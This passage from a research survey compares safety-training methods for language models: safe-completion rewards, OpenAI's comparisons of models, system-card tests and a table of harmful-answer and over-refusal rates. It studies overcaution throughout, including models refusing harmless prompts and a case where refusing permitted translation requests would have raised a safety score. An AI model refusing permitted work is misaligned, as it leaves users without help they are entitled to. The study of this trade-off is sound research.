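The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline, minor violation. Safe alternatives and well-explained refusals count towards the helpfulness score $h$. For example, if detailed circuit instructions score $h=0.9$ and $s=0.1$, a one-line refusal scores $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and general safety guidance with a pointer to licensed professionals scores $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, then multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.60. The model therefore learns to give the guidance. Like RAPO's reward, this one changes which answer gets the highest reward, not the prompt's weight in training.

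Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. They scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, for safe answers only. It rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit requests to allow more general information, which may explain part of the difference.

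The remaining failures were less severe. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe after safe-completion training than after refusal training. The share of answers they found safe was 90% after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training, and they rated the safe-completion answers more helpful by 53% to 30%.

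GPT-5 Thinking showed larger gains over o3, scoring 9 points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

Neither comparison reports how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly, which suggests that over-refusal did not get worse in ordinary use, but those prompts came from ChatGPT traffic and probably included few that resemble attacks.

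The tests in OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, are aimed mainly at harmful output. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI uses difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well, because its older tests had become too easy. The main measure is the share of answers that are not unsafe, so refusing a harmless request counts as a success. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, although its policy permits such translations. A model that refused those requests would have scored better but been less useful.

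### Weighted methods beside their baselines

The table compares each method that emphasises some examples with the baseline from the same study. "Harmful" is the share of harmful answers on that study's main attack test or closest equivalent, and "refused" is the share of harmless prompts refused. Each cell gives the method's figure first and the baseline's second. The tests differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A dash marks a cell without a matched pair of figures, not a value of zero.

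In every row that has both figures and a clear difference in refusals, the safer model refuses more harmless prompts. No row compares models with equal attack success, so the extra refusals could result from making a model safer by any method, rather than from the emphasis on risk. Only Staged-Competence shows a large safety gain without a visible increase in refusals of harmless prompts, and its only test of those refusals is XSTest.

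| Emphasis | Baseline | Harmful | Refused | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest half, with look-alikes, 8B | Random half, with look-alikes | 5.1% / 7.9% | 49.0% / 30.0% | WildJailbreak look-alikes |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes, 3B | Random half, with look-alikes | 3.4% / 6.8% | 66.2% / 52.4% | WildJailbreak look-alikes |
| Half weight on harmful examples | Full weight | 14% / 4% | 31.4% / 34.0% | OR-Bench-Hard |
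| Staged-Competence | Standard DPO | 20.9% / 37.4% | 0–1.6% for both | XSTest |
| SafeDPO | DPO on harmlessness labels | 0% / 18.5% | 12.4% / 4.0% | XSTest |
| ARES search data | PKU-SafeRLHF data | 5% / 12% | 10% / 9% | XSTest |
| AdvGame, attacker learns to attack | Attacker learns only the format | 8.5% / 16.6% | – | – |
| COMPASS, guided search | Random paths | 18.0% / 28.1% | – | – |
| Cat-DPO | Plain DPO | – | – | – |
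| Severity weights of 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 | Risk-neutral preference games | – | – | – |
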